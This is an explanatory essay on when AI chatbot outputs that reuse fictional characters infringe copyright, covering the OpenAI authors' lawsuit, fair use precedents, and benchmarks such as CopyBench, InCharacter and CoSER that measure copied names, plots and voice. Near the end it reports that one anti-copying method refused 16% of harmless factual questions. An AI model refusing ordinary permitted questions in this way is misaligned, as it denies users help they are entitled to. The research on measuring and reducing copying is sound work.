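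A character's voice can count in both halves of the test, because dialogue is on the extrinsic list and the way a character speaks contributes much to a book's feel. Voice may count for more in a chat, which often has no plot or setting worth comparing. It is unclear whether a court would compare the novel with a single reply or with the whole conversation. The choice could decide a case, because a hundred replies may together show all of a character's traits even if each shows only one.

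### The *Game of Thrones* outputs

George R. R. Martin, John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and other authors, along with the Authors Guild, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. They object to the downloading of their books, the training of models on them and what ChatGPT writes about them. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's writing, arguing that the authors had not shown any substantial similarity, but he refused on October 27, 2025.

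At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether a reasonable jury could decide in their favour. The complaint therefore met the requirement for copying by alleging that OpenAI had access to the books and that ChatGPT's outputs drew on them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The plaintiffs had not attached any outputs to the complaint, but Stein agreed to consider examples they submitted later. He discussed two, both about Martin's books.

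The first was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* lists the details that Stein picked out: Ned Stark becomes Hand, the king's chief minister; his son Bran falls after seeing Cersei and her brother Jaime together; Daenerys hatches dragons; and Jon Snow serves in the Night's Watch. Stein wrote that a more discerning observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". Although the summary left out many twists, he considered it an attempt to condense the protected elements.

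His remark about tone is hard to accept, since a synopsis has little of a novel's tone. Earlier cases better support his remark about plot and characters. In 1998 the Second Circuit ruled against *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher said it had copied only facts. The judges answered that what happens to invented people is expression rather than fact in the ordinary sense, because a writer made it up.

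The second example is closer to what people ask of character chatbots. According to 80 Level's *Judge Allows George R.R. Martin, Other Authors to Sue OpenAI*, the prompt asked for an outline of a sequel to *A Clash of Kings* that differed from Martin's third book, *A Storm of Swords*. ChatGPT proposed *A Dance with Shadows*, a title similar to that of Martin's fifth book, *A Dance with Dragons*. The outline added a new kind of dragon magic and a new claimant to the throne. It also continued the stories of Tyrion, Sansa, Robb, Daenerys, Cersei and Jon from the end of *A Clash of Kings*, as Wolters Kluwer's *Is ChatGPT allowed under EU copyright law* describes.

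Stein held that a jury could find the outline substantially similar too, because it used Martin's setting, plot and characters. Most of its events were new, but that was not a defense. Hand had taken the same view in 1936, when he wrote that a plagiarist cannot excuse himself by pointing to the parts he did not steal. But Stein considered the three elements together, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the characters would have been enough without the continent of Westeros and the war they are fighting. A chat in which Tyrion discusses a user's divorce would raise that question.

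OpenAI had cited Stein's earlier decision in its favour in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, where he found that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. In a footnote quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, he distinguished that case because the news summaries repeated only unprotected elements such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Apart from its facts, a news story contains little but its wording, which ChatGPT had changed, whereas a novel also has invented people and events that remain when the wording is removed.

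Stein added that he would have reached the same result with the ordinary observer test, but his decision was narrow. He did not rule on the authors' other examples, most of which he described as much less detailed, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*. He decided only that a jury could find that the two Martin outputs infringed, and he expressed no view on fair use.

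### The case since October 2025

The lawsuit has since proceeded without returning to those two outputs. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) seeks a ruling that OpenAI infringed by downloading the books and by training on them, and that unlicensed distribution of the books also infringed, but it doesn't seek a ruling on what ChatGPT writes for users. OpenAI (2026) argues in its brief that training was fair use. It adds in a footnote that any claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis, which Stein need not carry out now.

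OpenAI relies heavily on evidence that ChatGPT seldom repeats the books. Its expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million conversations and found 14 with verbatim or nearly verbatim text from the authors' 212 books, the longest of them 122 words. The authors' side reviewed a larger sample and found 31. But these counts measure literal copying. The search would have missed a whole conversation in which ChatGPT played Tyrion in fresh dialogue, and it would also have missed *A Dance with Shadows*.

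The brief also compares a model learning that John Adams was the second President with a model learning that Frodo Baggins is a hobbit with a magic ring. The comparison is fair as a description of training, since the model learns both from thousands of texts. The law treats them differently, for the reason the judges gave about *Seinfeld*. One detail about Frodo is too little to matter, but calling a few hundred of them facts would not make them free to use.

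A filing by the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity, and stated that its legal arguments applied to the book authors' claims as well as those of the *New York Times*. On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Writers Guilds and the Association of American Publishers supported the book authors, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association supported OpenAI. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the two sides had finished their written arguments by November 24 and that Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing. His decision about training will probably not settle when a generated character infringes.

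### Copy or sequel?

A new scene with an existing character could infringe either the reproduction right or the derivative work right, and plaintiffs usually claim both. The choice between them rarely decides whether there is infringement, because courts look for substantial similarity either way. It matters more for fair use, where a judge asks whether the new text competes in a market that belongs to the owner, such as the market for sequels.

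A 1998 Ninth Circuit case shows how little copying a sequel may need to infringe. Players of the video game *Duke Nukem 3D* could build their own levels, and a company called Micro Star sold a CD containing 300 of them. The files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for which of the game's pictures to put where. The court still ruled against Micro Star, holding that the levels told new stories about Duke and that the right to make sequels belonged to the game's owner. A persona prompt is somewhat similar, since it may contain none of the author's sentences and rely on the model to supply the character. The comparison is imperfect because the game displayed its original pictures, while a model writes new sentences.

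For prose, the closest case is still Salinger's suit over Mr. C, the 76-year-old Holden Caulfield. Judge Batts compared the novels' structures as well as their heroes. In both, Holden leaves an institution (a school in Salinger's book, a nursing home in Colting's), wanders around New York for several days, meets people from his past and is happiest with his sister Phoebe. So the ruling rested on more than the character, and a chatbot that gave an elderly Holden something quite different to do would copy less than Colting did.

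Colting argued that his book was a parody showing how badly Holden's attitudes would serve him in old age. Batts pointed out that Salinger's own novel already showed this. Colting had also described the book as a sequel before the lawsuit, and she thought the parody claim came later. She gave him a little credit for making Salinger a character, an author who brings his hero back in order to kill him, but not enough to save his defence. Salinger had no intention of writing a sequel, but Batts held that he also had the right not to write one. A chatbot company would therefore get little help from arguing that the author had no chatbot of his own that could lose sales.

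### Fair use for a borrowed character

A defendant who has taken protected expression can still win by proving fair use. The Copyright Act lists four factors that judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market or value. Novels are highly creative, so the second factor usually favours the author, but it seldom decides a case, and the parties mostly dispute the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

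In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had crudely mocked the romantic innocence of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court asked whether a new work is *transformative*, meaning that it "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". A parody can be transformative, even if it is made for profit, because it has to borrow from its target in order to mock it. A work that borrows only to get attention, or to make fun of something else, needs some other justification. The Court also held that market harm means replacing the original or its adaptations, so damage done by ridicule doesn't count, just as damage from a bad review doesn't.

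The best example in fiction is *The Wind Done Gone* (2001), in which Alice Randall retold *Gone with the Wind* from the point of view of Cynara, Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister. Randall reused Margaret Mitchell's characters, scenes and some dialogue. An appeals court in Atlanta agreed that the two novels were substantially similar but lifted the order that had stopped publication. The judges thought Randall's fair use defence would probably succeed because she was attacking Mitchell's picture of slavery and could hardly have done so without Mitchell's characters. A user who asked a model for a similar story would have a good fair use argument, but most role-play doesn't criticise the work it borrows from.

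The Supreme Court narrowed the idea of transformation in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984, a magazine paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let Andy Warhol use her portrait of the musician Prince for an illustration. Warhol made further versions without asking her. When Prince died in 2016, the foundation that owns Warhol's copyrights licensed one of those versions to a magazine publisher for $10,000. Warhol's picture had a different look and arguably a different meaning, but the Court considered the particular use. Like Goldsmith's photograph, the picture was used as a portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine story about him. The Court reasoned that if adding new meaning were enough, copyright owners would lose the right to adaptations, since almost every film version of a novel does that.

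On this reasoning, a paid chat with Hermione Granger that exists to entertain her fans is hard to defend, because the novels serve the same purpose. But a teacher who has a model answer as Hermione so that a class can check each reply against the book has a better case than an app that charges fans to chat with her, even if Hermione's lines are identical.

Users also like to put characters from one world into another, for instance by sending Holmes to Hogwarts. The book *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* did this by sending Captain Kirk and the crew of the *Enterprise* through landscapes from Dr. Seuss. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), Judge McKeown, who also wrote the Moodsters opinion, rejected fair use. She found that the book did not criticize Dr. Seuss and only gave his pictures a new setting. It closely copied 14 of the 24 pages of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and was marketed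 to the same buyers, people looking for a graduation present. Fair use would be easier to argue on the amount taken if a chat mixed two worlds without copying long passages, but mixing them is not transformative in itself.

### Fans and companies

Fans were defending their use of borrowed characters long before chatbots existed. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet argued in 1997 that non-commercial fan fiction should usually be fair use. The Organization for Transformative Works, a charity that runs a huge free archive of fan fiction, takes a similar position. Fans give minor characters a history, invent romances the author would never have written and challenge the ending. They don't charge for their stories, and people don't read them instead of buying the novel.

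Some of this applies to character chats. The user writes half of the conversation and often wants something the book never offered, such as a chance to ask Snape why he was so cruel. There is also little evidence of lost sales. OpenAI makes that argument about the authors' examples, saying that no one who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would choose a short summary instead, and that nothing shows that outlines for sequels have hurt the books. It also notes that Martin's own website links to other sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries.

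A company that sells the chats is not a fan, however, and courts have been unwilling to let a business borrow its customers' good purposes. The Authors Guild cites two examples in its argument about downloading that fit here better. The copy shop Kinko's lost a case over packets of book extracts, although the students who bought them used them for study. The oil company Texaco could not excuse mass photocopying of journal articles by saying that its scientists were doing research. Similarly, a user's tribute to Snape might be fair while the service that generates it for a monthly fee is not. (Which of them answers for an infringing chat is a separate question.)

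Scale affects the market factor as well. The judge considers the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the same sort". One fan's story has no measurable effect on Rowling's income, but a platform like Character.AI, where the character Sukuna had 333 million chats, could replace a licensed chatbot, and perhaps a sequel. The authors' brief quotes Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing, as saying on Twitter that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series. He may have been joking, but the remark is awkward for OpenAI, which says its product doesn't compete with novels.

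Giving a work away for free does not guarantee that it is fair use. The fans behind *Axanar* had raised over a million dollars from donors and planned to release their *Star Trek* film free of charge. The judge still rejected fair use before trial, partly because they stood to gain in other ways. They had also tried hard to stay faithful to *Star Trek*, which he took as a sign that they were continuing it rather than commenting on it. Developers who train models to stay in character are also aiming for faithfulness to the source.

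Matthew Sag, who described the Snoopy problem, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that a judge should decide whether training was transformative by looking at what the model produces under realistic conditions. This test helps a company that offers a general assistant, because most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to novels. It would help a role-play service much less, since its users come for the characters.

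### Four versions of Tull

Suppose four users ask a model for a detective scene, and its training data included all of the Maureen Tull novels.

The model gives one user a divorced, middle-aged private detective who drinks and has no patience with the police. The scene does not infringe, even if the model got the idea from the novels, because it copies only a character type. This has been about as settled as anything in copyright since *Nichols*.

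Another user gets Nora Quill, a former piano tuner who is deaf in her left ear and lives above a shop. These traits are more particular, and a reader who knows the novels would notice them. But Quill questions her witnesses directly and talks like any detective on television, so she behaves quite differently from Tull. The scene is probably lawful because of that difference and because a short list of traits is still close to an idea. The outcome becomes harder to predict with each trait the model adds, because nobody can say how many traits make a protected combination like Cogliostro.

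For the next user, the model also copies the character's voice and changes only the name. Quill now strikes a tuning fork when she stops believing a witness, says things she knows are wrong and waits for the correction, plays dominoes with her former husband, and tells liars, "You've gone flat." In New York this would probably infringe, since Mr. C's borrowed habits and vocabulary counted heavily against Colting. That prediction is only moderately certain, because Colting had also followed Salinger's plot and the case never reached a final judgment. It is less certain in the Ninth Circuit, where a judge might not protect a character who exists only in prose.

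The last user asks for Maureen Tull by name, in a case that her creator never wrote. If the scene also has her habits and voice, a court that protects Tull would almost certainly find it substantially similar. Stein's ruling on the sequel outline and the *Duke Nukem* decision suggest that the new case wouldn't change that. The name matters mainly as evidence of copying, so a paragraph that calls some ordinary detective Maureen Tull and takes nothing else would probably not infringe.

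Fair use is the least certain part of the analysis. A story that used Tull to attack the way crime novels treat deaf people might well qualify. After *Warhol*, an ordinary adventure story about Tull sold by subscription probably would not, though no American court has yet decided whether fair use covers text that a model wrote in a character's voice.

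## Measuring copied names and plot events

A court can spend months comparing one disputed story with one novel, but a developer who wants to know how often a model copies has to check thousands of outputs automatically, usually by counting the words each output shares with a book.

### Why shared words miss a retold story

ROUGE-L, a measure of this kind that Wang and colleagues used to score role-playing models, comes from research on automatic summaries. It finds the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, meaning the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has *L* words, the output has *m* and the original has *n*, the usual form of the score is

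2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Suppose a Maureen Tull novel contains the sentence "Tull struck the fork on the table and waited for him to correct her." A model writes, "The detective hit her tuning fork against the desk, then said nothing until the witness put her right." Both sentences describe the same event, but the only words they share in order are "the", "fork", "the" and "her". With 14 words in one sentence and 18 in the other, the score is 0.25. "Tull put the fork on the table and waited for him to pass her the salt" describes a different event, but it shares 12 words in order with the original and scores 0.80.

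Tests of word overlap don't detect copying in translation. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing copying, gives the example of a user who asks for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* in Spanish. Scharrenberg and Sun warn that a model can also pass these tests while its output closely follows a novel's plot, characters and narrative voice.

### How CopyBench works

To test literal copying in CopyBench, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 words from a novel and compared its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. They counted a continuation as copied if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.8. They used 758 passages from 16 books.

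The test for non-literal copying covers 118 novels that have a CliffsNotes study guide, which includes a plot summary. Chen and colleagues left out books published before 1923, because their American copyrights had expired. GPT-4 listed about 20 main events from each summary in short sentences, such as "Boo Radley saves Jem and Scout from Bob Ewell" for Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. It also listed the characters with their aliases, an average of nine per book.

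The researchers used each novel's first five events as separate story openings. They put each of these 590 openings into three differently worded prompts, for a total of 1,770. Every prompt asked for an original story of about 500 words, and two of the three wordings also told the model to keep the story distinct from existing copyrighted novels.

A small Google model, Flan-T5-XL, then reads each story in pieces of 128 tokens and decides whether any piece supports each event on the list. For characters, a program searches for exact matches of their names and ignores anyone whom the prompt has already named. A story counts as event copying if it contains at least five of the events, and as character copying if it contains at least three of the characters. (The wording of the paper leaves it unclear whether exactly five or three is enough, but Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*,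 a later paper with the same lead author, count both.)

Two stories from versions of Llama 2 70B, both given the opening "Scout Finch narrates her childhood in Maycomb, Alabama", show how the scoring works. One introduced Atticus, Jem, Dill and Tom Robinson. It scored one event and four characters, so it counted as character copying. It also included Lee's line "Somehow, it was hotter then", but neither count measures copied wording. The other story turned into horror, with glowing red eyes in the bushes, and scored zero on both counts.

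The remaining story opened with Atticus's appointment to defend Tom Robinson and followed Lee's plot through the trial, the guilty verdict and Tom's death while trying to escape from prison. It scored four events and no characters, since the opening had already named Scout, Atticus and Tom. It does not count as copying under CopyBench's thresholds, although it followed the novel more closely than the other two stories.

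Chen and colleagues had people check 82 stories chosen to cover the whole range of event scores. The name search agreed closely with the human readers, with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The event check scored 0.76. It found 87% of the events that the readers found, but only 68% of its detections were correct, so it reported over a quarter more events than they did. The event scores are therefore less accurate than the character scores and probably somewhat too high.

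### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

The models in the table are now history, but the differences between them are still useful. Each figure is the percentage of outputs that counted as copied:

| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
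| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The Llama models here are base versions, without chat training. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 copied more of everything than the 8-billion-weight version. Even the smaller version, which rarely recited a passage, filled about one story in 22 with a novel's characters.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, literal copying fell by four-fifths, while event copying more than doubled and character copying more than tripled. A developer who measured only literal copying would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was much safer. Chen and colleagues note that commercial models may have protections against copying, and protections that detect only matching text would produce this pattern.

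CopyBench also asks models factual questions about the novels. The larger Llama models answered more of them correctly, with Llama 3's score rising from 18.6 out of 100 for the small version to 40.0 for the large one. This is awkward for developers, because people want a chatbot that can discuss a book. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9 while copying much less than Llama 3 70B, so a model can answer questions about novels this well without copying as much as Llama does.

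### Remedies that block wording

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing copying. In *MemFree decoding*, a program checks each token as the model writes. If the token would complete a sequence of words on a stored list, the model has to choose another. In the story test, the list came from the full text of the novels. The other method was a *system prompt*, a standing instruction from the developer to be responsible and not to copy from copyrighted works "in any form".

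| Llama 3 70B | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| System prompt | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| MemFree decoding | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying but left the copying of names and plot events almost unchanged. A new sentence about Atticus Finch contains no long sequence from Lee's book for the program to block. The system prompt also made little difference, because the story prompts already asked for original work.

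Instruction tuning, the training on requests that follows pretraining, worked far better. A tuned model is more likely to follow the request for an original story, whereas a base model given an opening about Scout Finch continues into Lee's novel. That is probably part of the explanation, but Meta did not publish its tuning data, so outsiders can't tell whether the company also trained the model to avoid copying. The tuned model also did worse on questions about the books, scoring 30.2 to the base model's 40.0.

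Chen and colleagues tested nine tuned models. Character copying fell in all nine, but event copying rose in four. The largest proportional increase was in a version of Llama 2 13B, from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from about five to about 27 of 1,770 stories. Because the counts are so small and the event check makes mistakes, the increases are weak evidence that tuning causes event copying.

In ParaPO, researchers found passages that a model had memorised, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. This reduced literal copying. But on CopyBench, the number of stories with copied characters rose from 104 to 113 for the tuned model Tulu 3 8B, while the number with copied events fell from 36 to 22. Chen, Brahman and colleagues concluded that the method had little effect on non-literal copying. The training teaches a model to put the same content into different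 words, which non-literal copying also requires.

### What a name match can't show

CopyBench counts a character as copied when the character's name appears. Its list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Tom, Jack and Bob, so a story about three unrelated men with those names would reach the threshold. Accidental matches like this were probably rare in the test, because the openings came from the novels and the human readers agreed with nearly all the matches. They would be much more common in ordinary chatbot stories.

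Renaming a copied character causes the opposite error. Nora Quill, who has Maureen Tull's tuning fork, dominoes and way of catching liars, would score zero, and so would Mr. C, Colting's elderly Holden Caulfield. The event check might not catch a renamed copy either, since most of the listed events include names. If a lawyer called Henry shoots a rabid dog, the story doesn't strictly support the sentence "Atticus shoots a rabid dog".

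The program doesn't measure a character's personality or voice, which need other scoring methods. It scores an Atticus who is a cowardly, foul-mouthed gambler the same as one who talks and behaves exactly like Lee's. Copyright law takes nearly the opposite approach, since it doesn't protect the name but may protect the developed character.

The event list is also less specific than a court would want. One event, "Scout gets in fights at school because of her father's decision to defend Tom", is fairly particular. But the *Romeo and Juliet* example that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 includes "Romeo and Juliet fall in love instantly", which describes a great many love stories without the names. CopyBench weights all events equally and does not try to separate ideas from expression.

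Its prompts are also unusual because each one starts with an event from a famous novel, often with the hero's name in it. The scores therefore measure how much a model draws on the book after a strong hint. They don't measure how often Harry Potter appears when a user asks only for a boy wizard. That rate could be much lower, though GPT-4's tendency to put famous names into other people's stories suggests it isn't zero. Haviv and colleagues recommend treating benchmark scores as signals that a developer should reduce copying, not as findings of infringement. Chen and colleagues also warn against drawing legal conclusions from their scores.

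### Tests since 2025

Later researchers have reused parts of CopyBench, mostly to test remedies. *ISACL* (2025), a method for detecting leaks of copyrighted text from a model's internal state, used the benchmark's story prompts. *Anchored Decoding* applied its character count to Llama 3.1 70B. This remedy pairs the large model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far the large model's word choices can depart from the small one's. It gave a better balance between fluent writing and fewer copied names than the other remedies tested. The small model may also have learned the names, because much of its training text came from Wikipedia and its sister sites, which discuss many copyrighted novels.

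Published CopyBench scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 are harder to find, but other tests measure some of the same kinds of copying. *StoryScope* (2026) checked generated stories against human-written ones for shared 13-word sequences and longer near-copies, and flagged 0.70% of 50,672 comparisons. Exact overlaps appeared in 0.63% of GPT-5.4's stories, 0.66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.17% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The strongest cases involved often-reprinted works such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *The Call of Cthulhu*. Literal copying in stories is therefore rare, but this check, like ROUGE-L, would miss a retold plot.

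Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, looked for retold plots in stories that language models wrote in Urdu. In November 2025 they gave GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-Max only a title and asked for a story set in Pakistan. For 12 titles from existing works (four fables, three English classics and five Urdu stories), GPT-5.4 compared each result with the original on plot, theme, ending and characters. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek each faithfully retold three of the 12, and Qwen retold one. No model retold any of the Urdu stories, which are probably scarce in training data.

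Unlike CopyBench, this method has a separate category for stories that keep the plot but replace the characters. None of the 36 stories fell into it, which suggests that models seldom retell a memorised plot with new characters unless asked to. The sample is too small to prove this, and a title like "The Tortoise and the Hare" is close to a request for a retelling. A native speaker agreed with an AI judge's labels on ten of 13 pairs, and in the other three the judge had overestimated how much of the plot was copied.

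Programs that recognise renamed stories need training examples. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition in measuring how similar stories are, had language models write short plot summaries, then a second version of each with the same sequence of events but different names, places and details. A search for shared names would find no match between the two versions.

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic measure of retelling with human judgement. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five out-of-copyright novels, including *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*, and asked it 200 questions about events in them, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with the Count. A program scored how close each answer was in meaning to the matching passage, using the same kind of numerical comparison that ChatHaruhi uses to pick scenes. Passages from unrelated novels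 had an average similarity of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.095. The researchers set the threshold for retelling at 0.625, which is 3.09 standard deviations above that average and which unrelated passages should exceed only about once in a thousand comparisons.

The program flagged 5% of the answers. Two language researchers and a student of intellectual property law read a sample of 50. In 48% of these, at least two of the three readers judged that the answer reproduced distinctive content beyond a general summary. The program's threshold was strict enough to avoid false alarms, but it missed most of what the readers noticed.

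The human ratings also show more clearly how well the remedies work. One method makes words less likely if a small model trained on the five novels favours them. It reduced the share of answers that people flagged from 48% to 28%, and with this method the model refused only 1% of the questions. Another method checks the model's internal state before it answers and refuses if the question seems to call for protected content. It reduced the share to 8%, mostly because it blocked 84% of the questions about events, but it also refused 16% of harmless factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is.

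## Measuring copied personality and voice

To detect a renamed copy such as Nora Quill, a program has to compare her personality and way of talking with Maureen Tull's, which the name search used by Chen and colleagues doesn't do. Researchers do this in four main ways. They count a character's distinctive phrases, give the chatbot a personality test, have a language model score the text against written criteria, or remove the names and see whether anyone still recognises the character. They developed most of these methods to test how well chatbots play characters, so the methods need some adjustment before they can measure copying.

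### Counting phrases

Phrase counting compares everything the character says in the original with a much larger sample of ordinary writing. For each short phrase in the character's lines, a program works out how often it occurs per million words in both texts, then divides the character's rate by the ordinary rate. If Tull says "You've gone flat" six times in 20,000 words of dialogue, the rate is 300 per million. If the phrase occurs three times in a million words of ordinary text, the ratio is 300 / 3 = 100. Tull may say "I don't know" more often than "You've gone flat", but that phrase is also common in ordinary text, so its ratio will be close to 1.

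The program then searches a chatbot's replies for the phrases with high ratios. The simplest score is the number of these phrases per thousand words. A more refined score gives more weight to phrases with higher ratios, usually by adding up the logarithms of the ratios so that a single extreme phrase doesn't dominate the score.

The ratio is unreliable when the counts are small, as they usually are for catchphrases. If "You've gone flat" occurred once in the million words instead of three times, the ratio would rise from 100 to 300. If it never occurred, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number, such as 0.5, to every count, which would make the ratio 650. All three ratios indicate that the phrase is very characteristic of Tull, but the differences between them mean little.

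The choice of ordinary text also matters. If Holden Caulfield's speech were compared with today's web pages, his favourite words, such as "phony" and "lousy", would have very high ratios, partly because American teenagers of the 1940s used them more than people do now. A sample of American novels from around 1950 would better show how much of this was Holden's own. To separate a character's voice from the author's, the program can compare the character's lines with those of other characters in the same book.

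Phrase counting also misses habits that have no fixed wording, such as Tull's deliberate mistakes, and phrases that became associated with a character after the original texts. A program that learned Sherlock Holmes's phrases from Conan Doyle's stories would not count "Elementary, my dear Watson". Even a high score is only evidence of copying, as a catchphrase is in court.

### Personality tests

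Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to chatbots playing fictional characters. The Big Five Inventory, for example, measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate statements such as "values artistic, aesthetic experiences" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

A chatbot's ratings of itself are poor evidence of how it behaves. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots' answers with the impressions of people who had talked to them, and found only a weak relationship. *INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons. Filling in a form conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, so the chatbot may refuse, and the number it picks may contradict its ordinary conversation. In one example, a chatbot plays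 Zhong Li, an elegant character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. When the researcher asks for a number, the chatbot strongly disagrees with a statement about art. When the researcher asks in conversation whether he values art, he replies that it is everywhere in his homeland and lets people experience deeper emotions.

So InCharacter replaced the form with an interview. It turned each statement into an open question, asked the chatbot each one in a separate chat so that one answer couldn't influence the next, and had another language model rate the answers. Most versions of the rating step hid the character's name, because the rating model might have memorized the character's personality type from its training data. On 100 sets of answers, GPT-4's ratings were 89% accurate when checked against a person's, counting a difference of one point as half right.

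*InCharacter* interviewed chatbots playing 32 well-known characters, including some from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, using 14 personality questionnaires. The human labels for comparison came from the Personality Database, a website where fans vote on characters' personalities, and from two or three people who knew each character and filled in the same questionnaires. The best chatbots matched the human labels 80.7% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, because each trait counts only as high or low. When one set of chatbots rated themselves instead of being interviewed, 63.3% of their Big Five traits matched, and only 7.3% of the characters had every trait right.

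These are good results for a role-playing chatbot, but the score is too coarse to show copying. Five traits that are each high or low allow only 32 combinations, so any large collection of characters will include many with the same profile. Two grumpy, conscientious detectives may have nothing else in common. Judge Hand made much the same objection to the list of emotions in *Nichols*. A mismatch is more useful, since a Nora Quill who is trusting, cheerful and talkative is probably not much like Tull, even if they share details such as a tuning fork.

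A personality profile also doesn't measure voice. A chatbot could give Zhong Li's opinion of art in the style of a sports commentator and get the same score for openness.

### Acting out a scene

CoSER, the collection of dialogue from 771 novels, tests both personality and voice by having a model play a character. *ArcANE* classifies CoSER as a simulation test and InCharacter as a trait test in its table of benchmarks.

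*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from the acting teacher Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors to perform within a character's circumstances. The model receives the setting of a scene from a novel, a profile of each character and what each one wants. It then plays each character in turn, and no character can see another's private thoughts. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other texts against written criteria, compares the new scene with the original and deducts points for flaws. One of its four scores is for character fidelity, which *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* describes as how well the characters match their profiles from the book. The evaluation also includes automatic measures of shared wording.

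*ACTOR* gives examples of the flaws in such scenes. In one scene about the design of a dome, a small model had the character Tommaso address himself by name, then had two characters describe a handshake in almost the same words. A model fine-tuned by the CoSER researchers avoided the repetition and raised a question about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon turned into general reassurance.

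CoSER trained its models on 90% of the books. Every spoken line in the training data came from the novels, but a language model sometimes supplied the thoughts and actions. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, equalled or beat GPT-4o on the acting test and scored 75.8% on InCharacter. People who compared the models' scenes also ranked it first, with wins in 86.9% of its comparisons.

### The same score with opposite meanings

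A survey of role-playing chatbots, *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), defines character fidelity as how well a chatbot reproduces the intended character. Lawyers use the same verb for an infringement. On CoSER, the safest way to avoid losing points for fidelity would be to write the author's own scene again, which is the worst possible result for a copyright test. The researchers who built RoleLLM counted a high ROUGE-L score as success, and Chen and colleagues counted a high ROUGE-L score as copying. (RoleLLM's reference answers came from GPT-4, so its high scores didn't necessarily mean copying from the scripts.)

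Developers can still use these benchmarks to look for copying by changing the prompt. If the prompt asks for an original detective and the result scores high for fidelity to Maureen Tull, the model has probably copied her. If the prompt asks for Tull, a high score shows only that the model followed instructions, although her author may still object to the output. If developers publish their fidelity scores for protected characters, the characters' owners may use those scores as evidence.

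### A rubric based on copyright law

Other researchers have designed LLM judges to measure how similar two stories are. *AIStorySimilarity* (2024), which Scharrenberg and Sun call the closest forerunner of their system, compares stories separately for plot, character and theme. For plot and character, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It measures similarity of meaning but does not consider whether the similarity matters legally.

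Scharrenberg and Sun tried to include legal criteria in their system, PSALM (Probing Stylistic Appropriation by Language Models), which compares a generated passage with its source using ten evaluators. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, sequence of scenes, and the fictional world. The other four estimate how far the passage could count as parody, pastiche or quotation, and how much of it consists of stock elements.

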